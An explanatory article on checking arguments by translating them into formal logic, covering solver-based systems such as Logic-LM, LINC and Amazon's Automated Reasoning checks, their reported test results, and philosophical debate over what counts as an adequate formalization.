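# Checking natural-language arguments by translating them into formal logic or argumentation frameworks

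## What does it mean to check an argument by translating it into logic?

To check an argument by translating it into logic, someone rewrites its sentences as formulas and runs a program that works out whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The idea is old. Aristotle sorted arguments into patterns, and the founders of artificial intelligence designed programming languages to express human knowledge in logical form. Until recently, translation required a trained person or a hand-built grammar. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now attempt it for almost any text. They also add to the need for checking, because they write long, fluent arguments faster than readers can check them.

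In logic, an argument is a group of statements in which some, the premises, are meant to support another, the conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, so a valid argument can have false premises. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, the premises are that all toasters are made of gold and that everything made of gold is a time-travel device, and the conclusion is that all toasters are time-travel devices. This argument is valid but not sound, because a sound argument must be valid and have only true premises.

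On the usual view, whether an argument is valid depends on its form, the pattern that remains when you blank out the words for particular things and keep words such as "all", "not" and "and". Grammar is a poor guide to form. "Tony is a ferocious tiger" implies that Tony is a tiger, but "Clinton is a lame duck", which has the same grammatical structure, does not imply that Clinton is a duck. Logicians therefore use artificial languages that make the form explicit.

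The standard choice is first-order logic. It has names for individuals, predicates for their properties and relations, and symbols for "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "if … then" (→), "for all" (∀) and "there is" (∃). A formula is true or false only relative to a structure, which is a collection of one or more individuals that also specifies which individual each name stands for and which individuals each predicate applies to. An "if … then" formula is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. In *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, a survey of this kind of translation, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) credit first-order logic with a well-established balance between what it can express and how easily a computer can handle it.

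### Testing three sentences with a solver

Suppose that a language model, asked to make the case for a bus scheme, writes this:

> Cities that expand their bus networks see car traffic fall. Leeds has expanded its bus network. Car traffic will therefore fall in Leeds.

If cities are the only individuals under discussion, the translation needs one name, leeds, and two predicates. Expanded(x) means that city x has expanded its bus network, and Falls(x) means that car traffic falls in x. The premises become ∀x (Expanded(x) → Falls(x)) and Expanded(leeds), and the conclusion becomes Falls(leeds).

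According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, a valid argument is one without a counterexample. Here, a counterexample is a structure that makes both premises true and the conclusion false. There are infinitely many structures, so nobody can check them one by one. A solver, a program that decides whether formulas can be true together, uses a refutation test instead. It adds the negation of the conclusion to the premises and searches for a way to make them all true. If there is none, no counterexample exists and the argument is valid.

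Resolution, a common method, rewrites each "if … then" as an "or" and then cancels opposites. For example, it derives "p or r" from "p or q" and "not q, or r". The resolution proof for the bus argument takes five lines.

1. ¬Expanded(x) ∨ Falls(x): the first premise, true of any city x
2. Expanded(leeds): the second premise
3. ¬Falls(leeds): the negated conclusion
4. ¬Expanded(leeds): from lines 1 and 3, putting Leeds for x
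5. Contradiction: from lines 2 and 4

So the three starting formulas cannot all be true, and the argument is valid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001) gives an only slightly larger example that takes 21 lines by brute force and eight with a better search strategy. It says research problems can take thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps.

Now let the model write something that sounds much the same:

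> Cities that expand their bus networks see car traffic fall. Car traffic is falling in Leeds. Leeds must therefore have expanded its bus network.

The solver receives ∀x (Expanded(x) → Falls(x)), Falls(leeds) and the negated conclusion ¬Expanded(leeds). This time the three formulas are consistent, because they are all true in a structure with one city, Leeds, where traffic is falling and the bus network has not grown. The general premise holds there because it only constrains cities that have expanded their networks. In this structure, traffic in Leeds fell for some other reason, perhaps because a large employer closed.

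Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent, and Clark and Katz (2026) mention it in *FOL-Proof* as one way a language model can go wrong when it reasons unaided. It is easy to miss when the conclusion happens to be true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who infers that John Paul II is a pope because every pope lives at the Vatican and so does he. The premises and the conclusion were all true while he was alive, but the argument has the same faulty form.

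The counterexample also helps explain why an argument fails. Lalwani, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic*, tested the reasoning of someone who has met one tall man who loves cheese and now believes that all tall people like it. Their system wrote the argument as a single formula, "if the premises, then the conclusion", and passed its negation to a solver. This is the same test, because the formula is false exactly when the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The solver found a structure that satisfies the negation, and a language model described it in English: John is tall and likes cheese, Jane is tall, and nothing requires Jane to like cheese.

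A run can also end with no verdict, because no algorithm settles every question of validity in first-order logic. If the formulas contradict one another, a suitable method will find the contradiction in a finite number of steps, but nobody can say beforehand how many. If they don't, the search may go on forever. Solvers therefore work under a time limit. Many of the solvers that researchers pair with language models are SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, which combine one component for "and", "or" and "not" with others for particular subjects such as arithmetic, so they can handle a premise about a budget or a deadline as well as one about buses.

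### What the solver leaves open

A reader of the bus argument may want to know four different things.

- Does the conclusion follow from the formulas? The five-line derivation settles this, and it does.
- Do the formulas match the prose? The first formula covers every city without exception. Someone who writes that cities with bigger bus networks "see car traffic fall" may well mean most cities, and from a premise about most cities nothing certain follows about Leeds.
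- Are the premises true? Traffic counts from other cities bear on this, and so does a look at what Leeds actually built. No amount of logic helps.
- Does the argument give a reason to believe its conclusion? "Traffic will fall in Leeds, therefore traffic will fall in Leeds" is valid, and if traffic does fall it is even sound. It should not move anyone who had doubts.

A solver checks only whether the conclusion follows from the formulas. Mismatches between the formulas and the prose are the errors most likely to go unnoticed, because the solver's output looks equally authoritative whether the translation was good or bad. For example, if the translation of the faulty argument about Leeds reverses the arrow, the first premise becomes ∀x (Falls(x) → Expanded(x)). The solver then correctly reports that the conclusion follows from the formulas, even though it doesn't follow from the original paragraph.

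Brunello and colleagues warn that a bad translation can also produce the right verdict. If the translator had written the opening sentence of the original, valid argument as only Expanded(leeds) → Falls(leeds), the solver would still have reported a valid argument, even though the translation left out the claim about cities in general.

A formalization is faithful if its formulas mean exactly what the sentences mean. Clark and Katz make this precise by giving each sentence a set of admissible readings, each of which a formula can express. A proposed formula is faithful if it is equivalent to at least one of these readings, meaning that the two have the same truth value in every structure. A solver can test equivalence by another refutation, in which it looks for a structure that makes one formula true and the other false. If it proves that none exists, the formulas are equivalent. The hard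 part is obtaining the admissible readings, which the solver cannot supply.

A formula alone does not determine what it is about. Brunello and colleagues translate "The cube A is on the left of the tetrahedron B" as Cube(A) ∧ Tet(B) ∧ LeftOf(A, B). Renaming the predicates P₁, P₂ and R leaves the formula logically identical, but a reader could no longer tell that it concerns cubes, because the original names were only hints for humans. They conclude that before anyone can judge whether a formula is faithful, it needs a key giving the intended meaning of each symbol, and often background facts as well, such as that no cube is a tetrahedron. The sentences introducing Expanded and Falls were such a key, but many systems don't provide one.

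### Why use a solver on AI-written text

A derivation can be checked mechanically. Anyone can confirm line 4 above by reading lines 1 and 3, and a second program, written by other people, can check a proof of a hundred thousand lines in the same way. A counterexample can be checked too, and testing three formulas against an imaginary world with one city in it takes a minute. If an editor who doubts an argument written by a language model asks another model whether it holds, the reply is an opinion. Its reasons may contain the same sort of error as the argument, and the editor has no mechanical way to tell.

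Being able to recheck a solver's proof matters because solvers, like other software, have bugs. A proof method is called sound when its rules never lead from truths to a falsehood, which is different from the soundness of an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that turning a method into a working program always alters it somewhat, so the program's builders must take care to keep it sound. Someone who can recheck the proof does not have to trust that they did.

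There is some evidence of this contrast in practice. Clark and Katz compared a solver-based check with language models acting as judges on the narrower task of deciding whether a formula faithfully translates a sentence, and the models did substantially worse. However, Clark and Katz designed the solver-based system themselves, and its near-perfect score counts only the cases on which it gave a verdict. They also acknowledge the larger limitation that handing the reasoning to a solver moves language models' errors into the translation step rather than removing them.

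### How this differs from checking mathematics or code

Researchers call automatic translation of this kind autoformalization. In *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues define formalization as turning an expression in an informal language into a well-formed expression in a formal reasoning language that has the same meaning by some chosen criterion. They define autoformalization as formalization that a computer performs automatically. They reviewed 81 papers and trace the term to 2018 work on mathematics and proof assistants, which are programs in which a mathematician builds a proof and the computer verifies it. Later authors extended the term to everyday reasoning, and others do similar work in planning and knowledge representation without using the name.

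The mathematical origin can mislead. One of their examples is a problem from the 1987 International Mathematical Olympiad: prove that no function f from the non-negative integers to themselves satisfies f(f(n)) = n + 1987 for every n. Codex, a language model, translated it for the proof assistant Isabelle in a few lines. The translation takes a function on the natural numbers, assumes the equation and sets a contradiction as the goal to prove. Mathematicians agree on what "function", "non-negative integer" and "+" mean, and Isabelle's libraries already define them. Someone verifying a computer program also usually has a specification, a statement of what the program must do, before the checking starts. The specification may be bad, but people can argue about that separately.

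No library defines the terms in the bus paragraph, such as whether adding night services counts as expanding a network, or how far traffic must fall and over how many months. The translator has to make up the vocabulary, and two careful translators may well make it up differently. This is less of a problem only when a text is unusually explicit, which essays rarely are. Mensfelt and colleagues describe a story about a couple choosing between the opera and a football match, which gives each partner's happiness for every combination of choices. There are only four combinations, so a program can compare the payoffs for each one with the known correct values.

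Matching a formal statement to the informal one remains an unsolved problem even in mathematics, where the vocabulary is shared. Mensfelt and colleagues call it the field's biggest challenge. They write that a fully formal and automatic check of the match "appears impossible even in principle" because the meaning of ordinary language is itself informal. Researchers use substitutes instead, and often check whether the solver's final answer agrees with a known correct answer. The mistranslated bus argument would have passed that test.

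### Logics and argumentation frameworks

Arguments can be translated into many formal languages besides first-order logic. Temporal logics can express what happens before, after or always, and languages such as Prolog let a programmer write facts and rules and query them. In all of these, a program derives conclusions from the translated statements. This suits arguments whose conclusions are meant to follow with certainty, but it suits others badly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet seen a swan that was not white, so a swan called Smoothy is presumably white too. That inference is reasonable, but the refutation test rejects it because Smoothy may be a black swan, and it cannot show that the premises still give the conclusion some support.

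With argumentation frameworks, the translator instead picks out whole arguments and records which of them attack which, and a program computes which arguments a reader can accept given all the attacks. Suppose a critic answers the bus argument by pointing out that Leeds also widened its ring road, which will draw more cars. That attacks the forecast of less traffic, and if nothing answers the objection, a reader can no longer accept the forecast. If someone then shows that the council cancelled the road scheme, the objection is defeated and the forecast becomes acceptable again. A framework can therefore represent defeasible inference, which is reasonable inference that further information can overturn. The result still depends on translation, because a person or a model has to decide which passages are arguments and whether one really attacks another.

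## How do systems that pair a language model with a solver work?

Two research systems from 2023 established the basic design, in which a language model does the translating and a solver does the reasoning. They differ in how they handle bad translations.

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses the solver's error messages to revise translations. It shows a language model a few worked examples in a formal language and asks it to translate a new problem. The paper used three OpenAI models, including GPT-4. If the solver rejects the formulas, for example because a variable has no "for all" or "there is" governing it, the program sends the formulas and the error message back to the model. The model tries again until the formulas run or it reaches the limit on attempts.

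This fixed the formulas' syntax more than their meaning. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems written by experts, 79.9% of GPT-4's translations ran at the first attempt and 85.8% ran after repair. Among the translations that ran, 80.4% led to the right answer before repair and 79.9% after it. Error messages can reveal malformed formulas, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning produces none. In one case, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote Dan > Eve, which a solver runs without an error.

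*LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) has a language model translate each problem into first-order logic ten times and gives each translation to Prover9, a theorem prover. Prover9 returns True, False or Uncertain, or fails if the translation has a syntax error. The system takes the most common answer, so a mistake that appears in only two of the ten translations is outvoted.

With GPT-4 on FOLIO, LINC got 72.5% of answers right, against 75.3% for the same model reasoning step by step in English, a difference that was not significant. The two methods made different kinds of mistakes. When LINC answered True or False, it was right 93% of the time (its precision), against 81% for the English reasoning. But it found only 60% of the problems whose answer was True or False (its recall), against 75%. Olausson and colleagues attribute this to translations often losing information but rarely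 inventing it. One problem has the premises that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The translation left out the fact that Harry is a person, so Prover9 could not conclude that he gained knowledge.

Two translations can produce the same answer but mean different things, so a vote over answers can miss a mistranslation. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives the example of a formula with ">" reversed to "<". Both versions can be true, so the solver correctly returns the same verdict for each. The paper calls the guarantee that such systems offer "powerful but conditional". Catching the reversed sign requires comparing the formulas themselves, as Amazon's checker does.

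### Building the rules once

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, made Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) generally available on 6 August 2025, according to its announcement *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025). The checker is part of Guardrails, a set of safeguards that AWS customers can put around a chatbot. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, most of them AWS staff, describes the checker's design and Amazon's own tests of it.

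ARc checks whether a chatbot's answer to a customer's question follows from a company's written policy, which is a narrower task than the 2023 systems perform. Logic-LM and LINC translate the background and the question together for each problem, whereas ARc translates the policy once, in advance, so that people can correct the translation before anyone relies on it.

An and colleagues illustrate this with an invented park:

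- Admission costs $50, and 75% of that in the low season.
- Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount brings a $10 processing fee.
- Visitors may pay up to half of the final admission in credits. Each credit counts for a dollar and costs 60 cents, and the park sells them in fives.
- Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to what the visitor spends.

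ARc builds a rule model (Amazon's term is "policy model") from such a text. The model lists variables, each with a type and an English description, and rules that connect them. For example, the variable isLowSeason is either true or false. One rule is (=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee))), where each operator comes before the things it applies to. It means that in the low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee. Unlike the bus argument, whose first premise was about every city, ARc's rules have no "for all", because the variables describe only the customer whose question is being answered. An and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that policy documents lack complex uses of "all" and "some" because they are written for people to read.

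A language model translates the text one passage at a time and, as in Logic-LM, uses error messages to repair malformed rules. Different passages may name the same thing differently, so the program then groups similar variables and merges each group into one. One 274-page document yielded 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

People can then check the rule model in several ways. An automatic check lists unused variables and contradictory rules. For people who don't read formal notation, fixed templates turn the rules into stilted English, which avoids the risk of a language model misreporting them. The customer can also write test questions with expected results or have a solver generate test cases from the rules. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* also describes a "fidelity report" that links every rule to the statements in the document that support it and scores how much of the document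 the rules cover.

According to AWS's documentation, the English descriptions of the variables are the most important factor in accurate translation. Suppose an employee writes that she has worked somewhere for two years, but the parental leave rule measures tenure in months. If the description of tenureMonths is only "How long the employee has worked", the models may not convert two years to 24 months, or may leave out the variable. A good description gives the unit and mentions the conversion. It serves the same purpose as the key to the formulas for the bus argument.

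### Translating each answer three times

When the chatbot answers a question, language models turn the question and answer into pairs of a premise P and a conclusion C. The sentence "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park" becomes the premise totalAdmissionFund ≥ 50 and the conclusion isEntryAllowed. The language models may only use variables from the rule model.

Three models translate the text independently, and a solver compares the translations. For each pair of a premise P and a conclusion C, ARc's confidence score is the share of the three translations that logically imply "if P, then C". The score doesn't change if one model writes "the fund is at least 50" and another "the fund is not below 50", since each implies the other. A translation that contradicts P does not count, because "if P, then C" is true whenever P is false, so such a translation would support any conclusion.

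If two of three models translate an answer as "entry is not allowed" and the third translates it as "entry is allowed", ARc returns both translations, with scores of 2/3 and 1/3. The default threshold is 3/3, but customers can lower it.

AWS's documentation describes the score as the share of models with equivalent interpretations, but the published definition is a little looser: it counts every model whose translation implies the one being scored. Suppose that two models write "if the visitor is a senior and it is the low season, entry is not allowed", and the third omits the season. The third model's broader claim implies the narrower one, so the narrower claim scores 3/3. The narrower claim does not imply the broader one, which scores 1/3 and falls below the threshold. ARc then flags the disagreement.

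This improves on a vote over answers, since the reversed ">" would show up as a disagreement even if the solver's verdict stayed the same. But it still measures agreement, so if all three models misread a sentence in the same way, they produce the same wrong formula with a score of 1.0. An and colleagues report that ambiguous pronouns and unstated time limits still lead to wrong formulas. Disagreement can also help people fix the original text. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) treats persistent disagreement between translations as a sign that the requirement has more than one plausible reading, and uses cases where the readings differ to help people reword it.

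### The seven verdicts

ARc gives each pair one of seven verdicts by checking the conditions in the table from top to bottom and stopping at the first that holds. M is the rule model, and ⊨ means that the statement on its right must be true if everything on its left is true.

| Verdict | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | Size limits exceeded | The text or its translation is too long |
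| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence below the threshold | The models disagree about what the text means |
| NoTranslations | No formula available | The rule model has no variables for what the text talks about |
| Impossible | M ⊨ ¬P | The premise contradicts the rules |
| Invalid | M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C | Given the rules and the premise, the conclusion must be false |
| Valid | M ∧ P ⊨ C | Given the rules and the premise, the conclusion must be true |
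| Satisfiable | Neither C nor ¬C follows from M ∧ P | The conclusion may be true or false |

ARc checks whether the premise contradicts the rules, the case it labels Impossible, before it looks at the conclusion. If they contradict each other, no situation makes both true, so the refutation test would find no counterexample to any conclusion. Every answer would then come out as both Valid and Invalid.

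ARc returns an Impossible, Invalid or Valid verdict with the rules that produced it, which another theorem prover can check. For a Satisfiable verdict, it returns two sets of values, one that makes the conclusion true and one that makes it false. If an answer contains several claims, the overall result is the worst verdict among them, and AWS ranks TranslationAmbiguous as worse than Invalid.

A Valid result covers only what the language models translated. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the rule model has a variable for having a note but none for the note being fake, the claim may be marked Valid. ARc lists the parts it could not translate, and AWS tells customers to treat them as a warning.

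### Can the senior afford the park?

A visitor to the invented park writes that he is a senior, wants to come in the low season and has a budget of $35.40. The chatbot answers that his budget is not enough.

The obvious calculation supports the chatbot. The low-season fee is 0.75 × $50 = $37.50. The 40% discount reduces it to $22.50, the processing fee raises it to $32.50, and 10% tax brings the total to $35.75, which is 35 cents more than he has.

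Using credits cuts the discount to 25%, but the total still fits his budget. The fee is 0.75 × $37.50 = $28.125, or $38.125 with the processing fee. He can pay up to half of that in credits, which come in fives, so he can use 15. These cost him $9 and cover $15, leaving $23.125 to pay in cash. He therefore spends $32.125 before tax and about $35.34 after tax, which is six cents under his budget.

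All three models translated the exchange in the same way. The premise is that the visitor is a senior, it is the low season and his fund is 35.4, and the conclusion is that entry is not allowed. The solver found one set of values with three packs of credits, where entry is allowed, and another with no credits, where it is not, so the verdict is Satisfiable. When asked to judge the chatbot's answer, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic models that have since been replaced, both approved it. They mentioned credits but dismissed them because of the smaller discount, without working out the price.

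A person would probably call the chatbot simply wrong, since the visitor asked whether he could get in and there is a way. The verdict is milder because the rule model's isEntryAllowed variable depends on how this visitor pays, and the exchange doesn't establish whether he buys credits. "Can I visit?" asks whether some way of paying works, and rules without "there is" do not express that directly. The mismatch does no harm here, because Satisfiable is not an approval and the two sets of values show where the answer went wrong. Still, people who vet a rule model need to check what its variables mean as well as its arithmetic.

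### What Amazon's test found

An and colleagues tested ARc on ConditionalQA, a public collection of questions about policy documents whose answers are correct only under stated conditions. They made wrong answers from the right ones by deleting a condition, adding a false one or merging two that conflict, and they added some questions with no answer in the documents. The resulting set, ConditionalQA-logic, has 377 valid and 186 invalid items. They ran each of the 563 items three times, for 1,689 decisions, using rule models that nobody had vetted.

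In the ARc evaluation, a decision counts as an approval only if the verdict is Valid. The main measure, called soundness, is one minus the share of all decisions that are wrong approvals. "Soundness rate" is a better name, because it doesn't measure whether an argument's premises are true. ARc made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions (0.6%), so its soundness rate is 99.4%.

| Checker | Soundness rate | Precision | Recall | Wrong approvals |
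|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations must agree | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% | 10 |
| ARc, two of three must agree | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% | 14 |
| ARc, a single translation | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% | 27 |
| LINC | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% | 1 |
| Logic-LM | 98.0% | 86.4% | 18.6% | 33 |
| Three language-model judges, unanimous | 98.2% | 92.4% | 32.4% | 30 |
| One language-model judge, extended thinking | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% | 49 |

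Translating three times cut ARc's wrong approvals from 27 to 10, but it also cut its correct approvals from 317 to 169, out of 1,131 answers it should have approved. At this strict setting, ARc approves about one correct answer in seven.

A checker that approves nothing scores 100% on the soundness rate, because it makes no wrong approvals. One that approves everything still scores 67% on this test, because two thirds of the items are valid. The useful differences between checkers therefore all fall between 67% and 100%, and a checker can raise its score by giving no verdict. LINC scored 99.9% in large part because it failed to produce a verdict in 696 of the 1,689 decisions, and Amazon's totals count those failures as answers that LINC did not approve. ARc failed to produce a verdict five times.

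An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention. They chose it over precision because their customers run chatbots that handle thousands of exchanges a day and want to know how likely any given exchange is to end in a wrong approval. To counter the reward for abstaining, they also report recall, and among checkers with a high soundness rate they prefer the one with the higher recall. They also argue that withholding approval does little harm, because the chatbot can revise the answer or pass the user to a person.

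That is a reasonable choice for someone who runs a call centre, but a customer who reads an approved answer needs to know how often approved answers are wrong. In this test, 10 out of 179 were wrong, or about one in 18. That rate depends on how accurate the chatbot is. Suppose that only a fifth of its answers are correct and ARc behaves as it did in the test. Out of 1,000 answers, ARc would approve about 30 of the 200 correct ones and 14 of the 800 wrong ones. Nearly a third of the approved answers would be wrong, even though the soundness rate would still be 98.6%.

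ARc's precision is also only slightly higher than that of the language-model judges. It scored 94.4%, against 92.7% for the single judge with extended thinking, which approved well over three times as many correct answers. ARc wrongly approved only ten answers over three runs of the same items, so as few as four items could account for the errors. Amazon tested its own product on answers it had altered by rule, and An and colleagues say such answers may not capture the kinds of errors that real language models make.

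Amazon's marketing is harder to reconcile with these results. AWS published *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) and, in the same month, a release notice promising "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". Neither announcement explains how AWS measured this. In the research paper, only ARc's soundness rate is 99%. Its accuracy, the share of decisions that were right, is 42.4%, and it detected 14.9% of the correct responses. The best accuracy in the comparison was 83.8%, from SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistency between several sampled answers.

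### Vetting the rules and revising the answers

Limited evidence suggests that vetting the rules improves both soundness and recall. An and colleagues used 62 test items on Ryanair's refund policy to compare the raw rule model with a version that people had spent several hours correcting. Wrong approvals fell from two to none, raising soundness from 96.8% to 100%, and correct approvals rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, raising recall from 25% to 45.5%. Only about a third of the items were new to the people correcting the model, who had run some of the others as they worked, so the gain on new questions may be smaller.

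The problems found during vetting are more informative than the percentages. Under the policy, passengers may be entitled to a refund if their departure is delayed by at least five hours, but it is unclear whether this includes people who waited and then flew. Neither a solver nor a better language model can resolve this ambiguity. Elsewhere, the first translation missed exceptions that appear later in the document, such as the one for passengers denied boarding.

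ARc's explanations can also help a language model correct its answers. Using vetted policies from six businesses, An and colleagues had a model rewrite every answer that was not Valid, using ARc's feedback, and then rechecked the result. After three rounds, the share of Valid answers rose from 9% to 46%. Most of the gain came from Satisfiable answers, where the two sets of values show which condition is missing. In the park example, these values could prompt the chatbot to mention credits. Answers improved much less when the models could not translate them consistently, and for those An and colleagues recommend changing the rule model.

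The 46% is ARc's own count, and each revision gives a wrong answer another chance to pass the checker. In a related experiment on ConditionalQA-logic, with unvetted rules and up to ten rounds of revision, the share of answers that ARc approved rose from 10.5% to 23.6%. An and colleagues then had language-model judges assess the final answers using two methods. Measured against these methods, ARc's soundness rate was 89.9% and 93.9%. Since ARc had approved less than a quarter of the answers, these rates imply that the two methods rejected about 43% and 26% of its approvals, respectively. Many of these rejections may be mistakes, because the judges are fallible and the stricter method had approved only a third of the correct answers in the main test. Still, a soundness rate from a single pass may not hold after ten rounds of revision.

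Some of ARc's limits are practical. Three translations take 5 to 15 seconds on average and require three model calls. According to AWS's documentation, the service handles only US English and does not protect against manipulated input. It also reports its findings without blocking anything, so each customer has to decide what to do with an answer that fails. An and colleagues add that numerical tables, cross-references and implicit assumptions in a policy are hard to formalize without human help.

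### What the rule document supplies

ARc starts from a document that somebody has the authority to interpret. If the park's policy sets the discount at 40%, the discount is 40%, and nobody needs to ask whether the rule is true. If a word in the policy is unclear, the company can decide what it means, record that meaning in a variable's description, and use it for every later question. Several hours of vetting are worthwhile when the same rules will check thousands of answers.

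The paragraph about buses in Leeds has none of this. Its first premise is a claim about the world that other people may dispute, and an essay is normally checked once. Without a rule model, the translator has to write the vocabulary, premises and conclusion in one go, as Logic-LM and LINC do. Three models could still translate the paragraph separately, but someone would first have to write a shared list of variables so that a solver could compare their formulas.

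*Prove What You Can* (2026) describes a design that needs less preparation. It treats each step in a language model's reasoning as a small argument, with the statements the model cites for that step as premises, and sends it to Prover9. The system drops any step it cannot translate or prove, and does not count it against the model. The share of steps that pass determines whether the reasoning as a whole is labeled fully, partially or not validated. This design could be adapted to an essay, where it would catch a step that does not follow from the ones before it. But its task is to decide whether a given conclusion follows from statements supplied at the start. If two editors disagree about what a word in an essay means, they have no policy or company to consult.

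## Does a sentence have only one correct logical form?

People can agree on what every word in a sentence means and still disagree about its formula. Suppose an editor writes:

> Every reviewer found a flaw.

This may mean that each reviewer found at least one flaw, possibly a different one each time (the any-flaw reading). It may also mean that all the reviewers found one particular flaw (the same-flaw reading). The two formulas use the same predicates in a different order:

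- Any-flaw: ∀x (Reviewer(x) → ∃y (Flaw(y) ∧ Found(x, y)))
- Same-flaw: ∃y (Flaw(y) ∧ ∀x (Reviewer(x) → Found(x, y)))

Logicians call the part of a formula that "for all" or "there is" governs its scope, so this is a scope ambiguity.

The editor concludes, "So there is a flaw that every reviewer found." This conclusion has the same-flaw formula. If the premise has the same-flaw reading too, it is identical to the conclusion and the argument is trivially valid. If the premise has the any-flaw reading, a solver finds a counterexample with two reviewers, where Ana found only a missing control group and Ben found only an arithmetic error.

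Brunello and colleagues use "Every student passed some exam" to show that a sentence need not determine a unique formula even when the vocabulary is fixed. This kind of ambiguity can be dangerous in a specification for a machine. *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) gives the example "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area". If "a hazardous area" is inside the scope of "every rover", each rover can stay out of all such areas. If the scopes are reversed, there is some hazardous area that every rover can avoid, but the rovers may drive into the others.

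Small words can also be ambiguous. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which corrects two collections of sentences paired with formulas, lists several recurring types. "Either … or" may or may not allow both options, and "some" with a plural noun may mean at least one or at least two. The paper reads "either … or" as "one or the other but not both" and "some" as "at least one", and flags the sentences as ambiguous. The choice of reading can determine whether an argument is valid. For example, "Either the server is down or the password is wrong; the server is down; so the password is not wrong" is valid only if "either … or" rules out both being true.

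### Choosing the predicates

"The agent deleted the file quietly, so the agent deleted the file" is a good argument. But a translator who turns each verb phrase into one predicate gets DeletedQuietly(agent, file) as the premise and Deleted(agent, file) as the conclusion. Nothing in the translation connects the two predicates, so a solver finds a structure in which the premise is true and the conclusion is false. The translated argument is therefore invalid.

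Davidson (2001), in an essay that first appeared in 1967, treats such sentences as claims about events and turns their adverbs into predicates of those events. The premise becomes:

∃e (Deletion(e) ∧ By(e, agent) ∧ Of(e, file) ∧ Quiet(e))

In words, there was an event that was a deletion, was done by the agent, was done to the file, and was quiet. The conclusion is the same formula without Quiet(e). Any event that satisfies the longer formula also satisfies the shorter one, so the argument is valid.

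The translator could instead keep the single predicates and add a rule that anyone who quietly deletes something also deletes it. This works for one adverb, but "quietly", "deliberately" and "at midnight" give eight combinations, including the plain verb, and each needs its own predicate and rules linking it to the others. Davidson's method needs only one new predicate for each adverb.

The event analysis also has drawbacks. Its formula asserts that events exist, which the English sentence never mentions, and the method fails for many modifiers. If a translator made "almost" a predicate of deletions, a solver could prove from "The agent almost deleted the file" that the agent deleted it.

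Sentences with the same grammatical structure can need different logical forms. "Sam and Sue are doctors" means that Sam is a doctor and Sue is a doctor, but "Tom and Dick weigh 200 kilograms" most naturally gives their combined weight.

It is also unclear how far a formalization should break down a word's meaning. Baumgartner and Lampert (2007), in *Adequate Formalization*, discuss "Cameron is a mother, therefore Cameron is a woman". The argument is invalid if "mother" and "woman" are each translated as a single predicate, but valid if "mother" is translated as "woman who has a child". They argue that anyone who accepts Davidson's hidden events has no good reason to refuse to analyze "mother" this way.

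### What makes a formalization adequate?

Most philosophers who have written on this agree that a formula must not support inferences that the sentence does not. Peregrin and Svoboda call this the principle of reliability. If an argument form containing the formula is valid, ordinary arguments of that form must be intuitively correct. The event formula for "almost deleted" fails this test. *Holistic Inferential Criteria of Adequate Formalization* (Reinmuth, 2020) examines Peregrin and Svoboda's account in detail.

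A formula can be correct in this sense just because it is uninformative. Baumgartner and Lampert point out that a single letter p, standing for the whole sentence, is always correct, because so little follows from it. Peregrin and Svoboda therefore add a principle of ambitiousness, which favors the formula that makes more of the intuitively correct arguments valid. DeletedQuietly(agent, file) is reliable, but Davidson's formula is more ambitious.

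These two principles do not distinguish between equivalent formulas, so they allow the same formula for "Not all Martians are green" and "Some Martians are not green". If both sentences had the same formula, proving them equivalent would be trivial. Peregrin and Svoboda use similarity to the sentence's grammar as a tie-breaker. It can't be a strict rule, since the standard formula for "Men are mortal" has a universal quantifier and a conditional, though the sentence contains neither "all" nor "if".

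Georg Brun's *Adequate Formalization and De Morgan's Argument* summarizes his three kinds of criteria for adequately formalizing a sentence. The formula should be true under the same conditions as the sentence, its syntax should correspond to the sentence's, and the formalization should be systematic, which includes treating similar sentences alike and adding detail step by step. Being systematic also limits how much two adequate formalizations of a sentence can differ. Unless they are equivalent, one must be a more detailed version of the other, or a third adequate formalization must be a more detailed version of both.

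Under this condition, replacing the predicate DeletedQuietly with Davidson's event formula adds detail, so both can be adequate formalizations of one meaning. But the any-flaw and same-flaw formulas must express different meanings, because adding detail cannot turn a formula that begins with "for all" into one that begins with "there is".

The criteria don't settle every case. A traditional example is the argument "Every horse is an animal, so every head of a horse is a head of an animal". The obvious formula for the conclusion means that whatever is the head of some horse is the head of some animal. Lampert and Baumgartner proposed another, which means that every horse with a head is an animal with a head. The two differ only if one head could belong to two creatures, so they agree in ordinary situations. Brun rejects the second formula because treating similar sentences alike would not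 produce it. Reinmuth replies that Brun does not regard that rule as strict.

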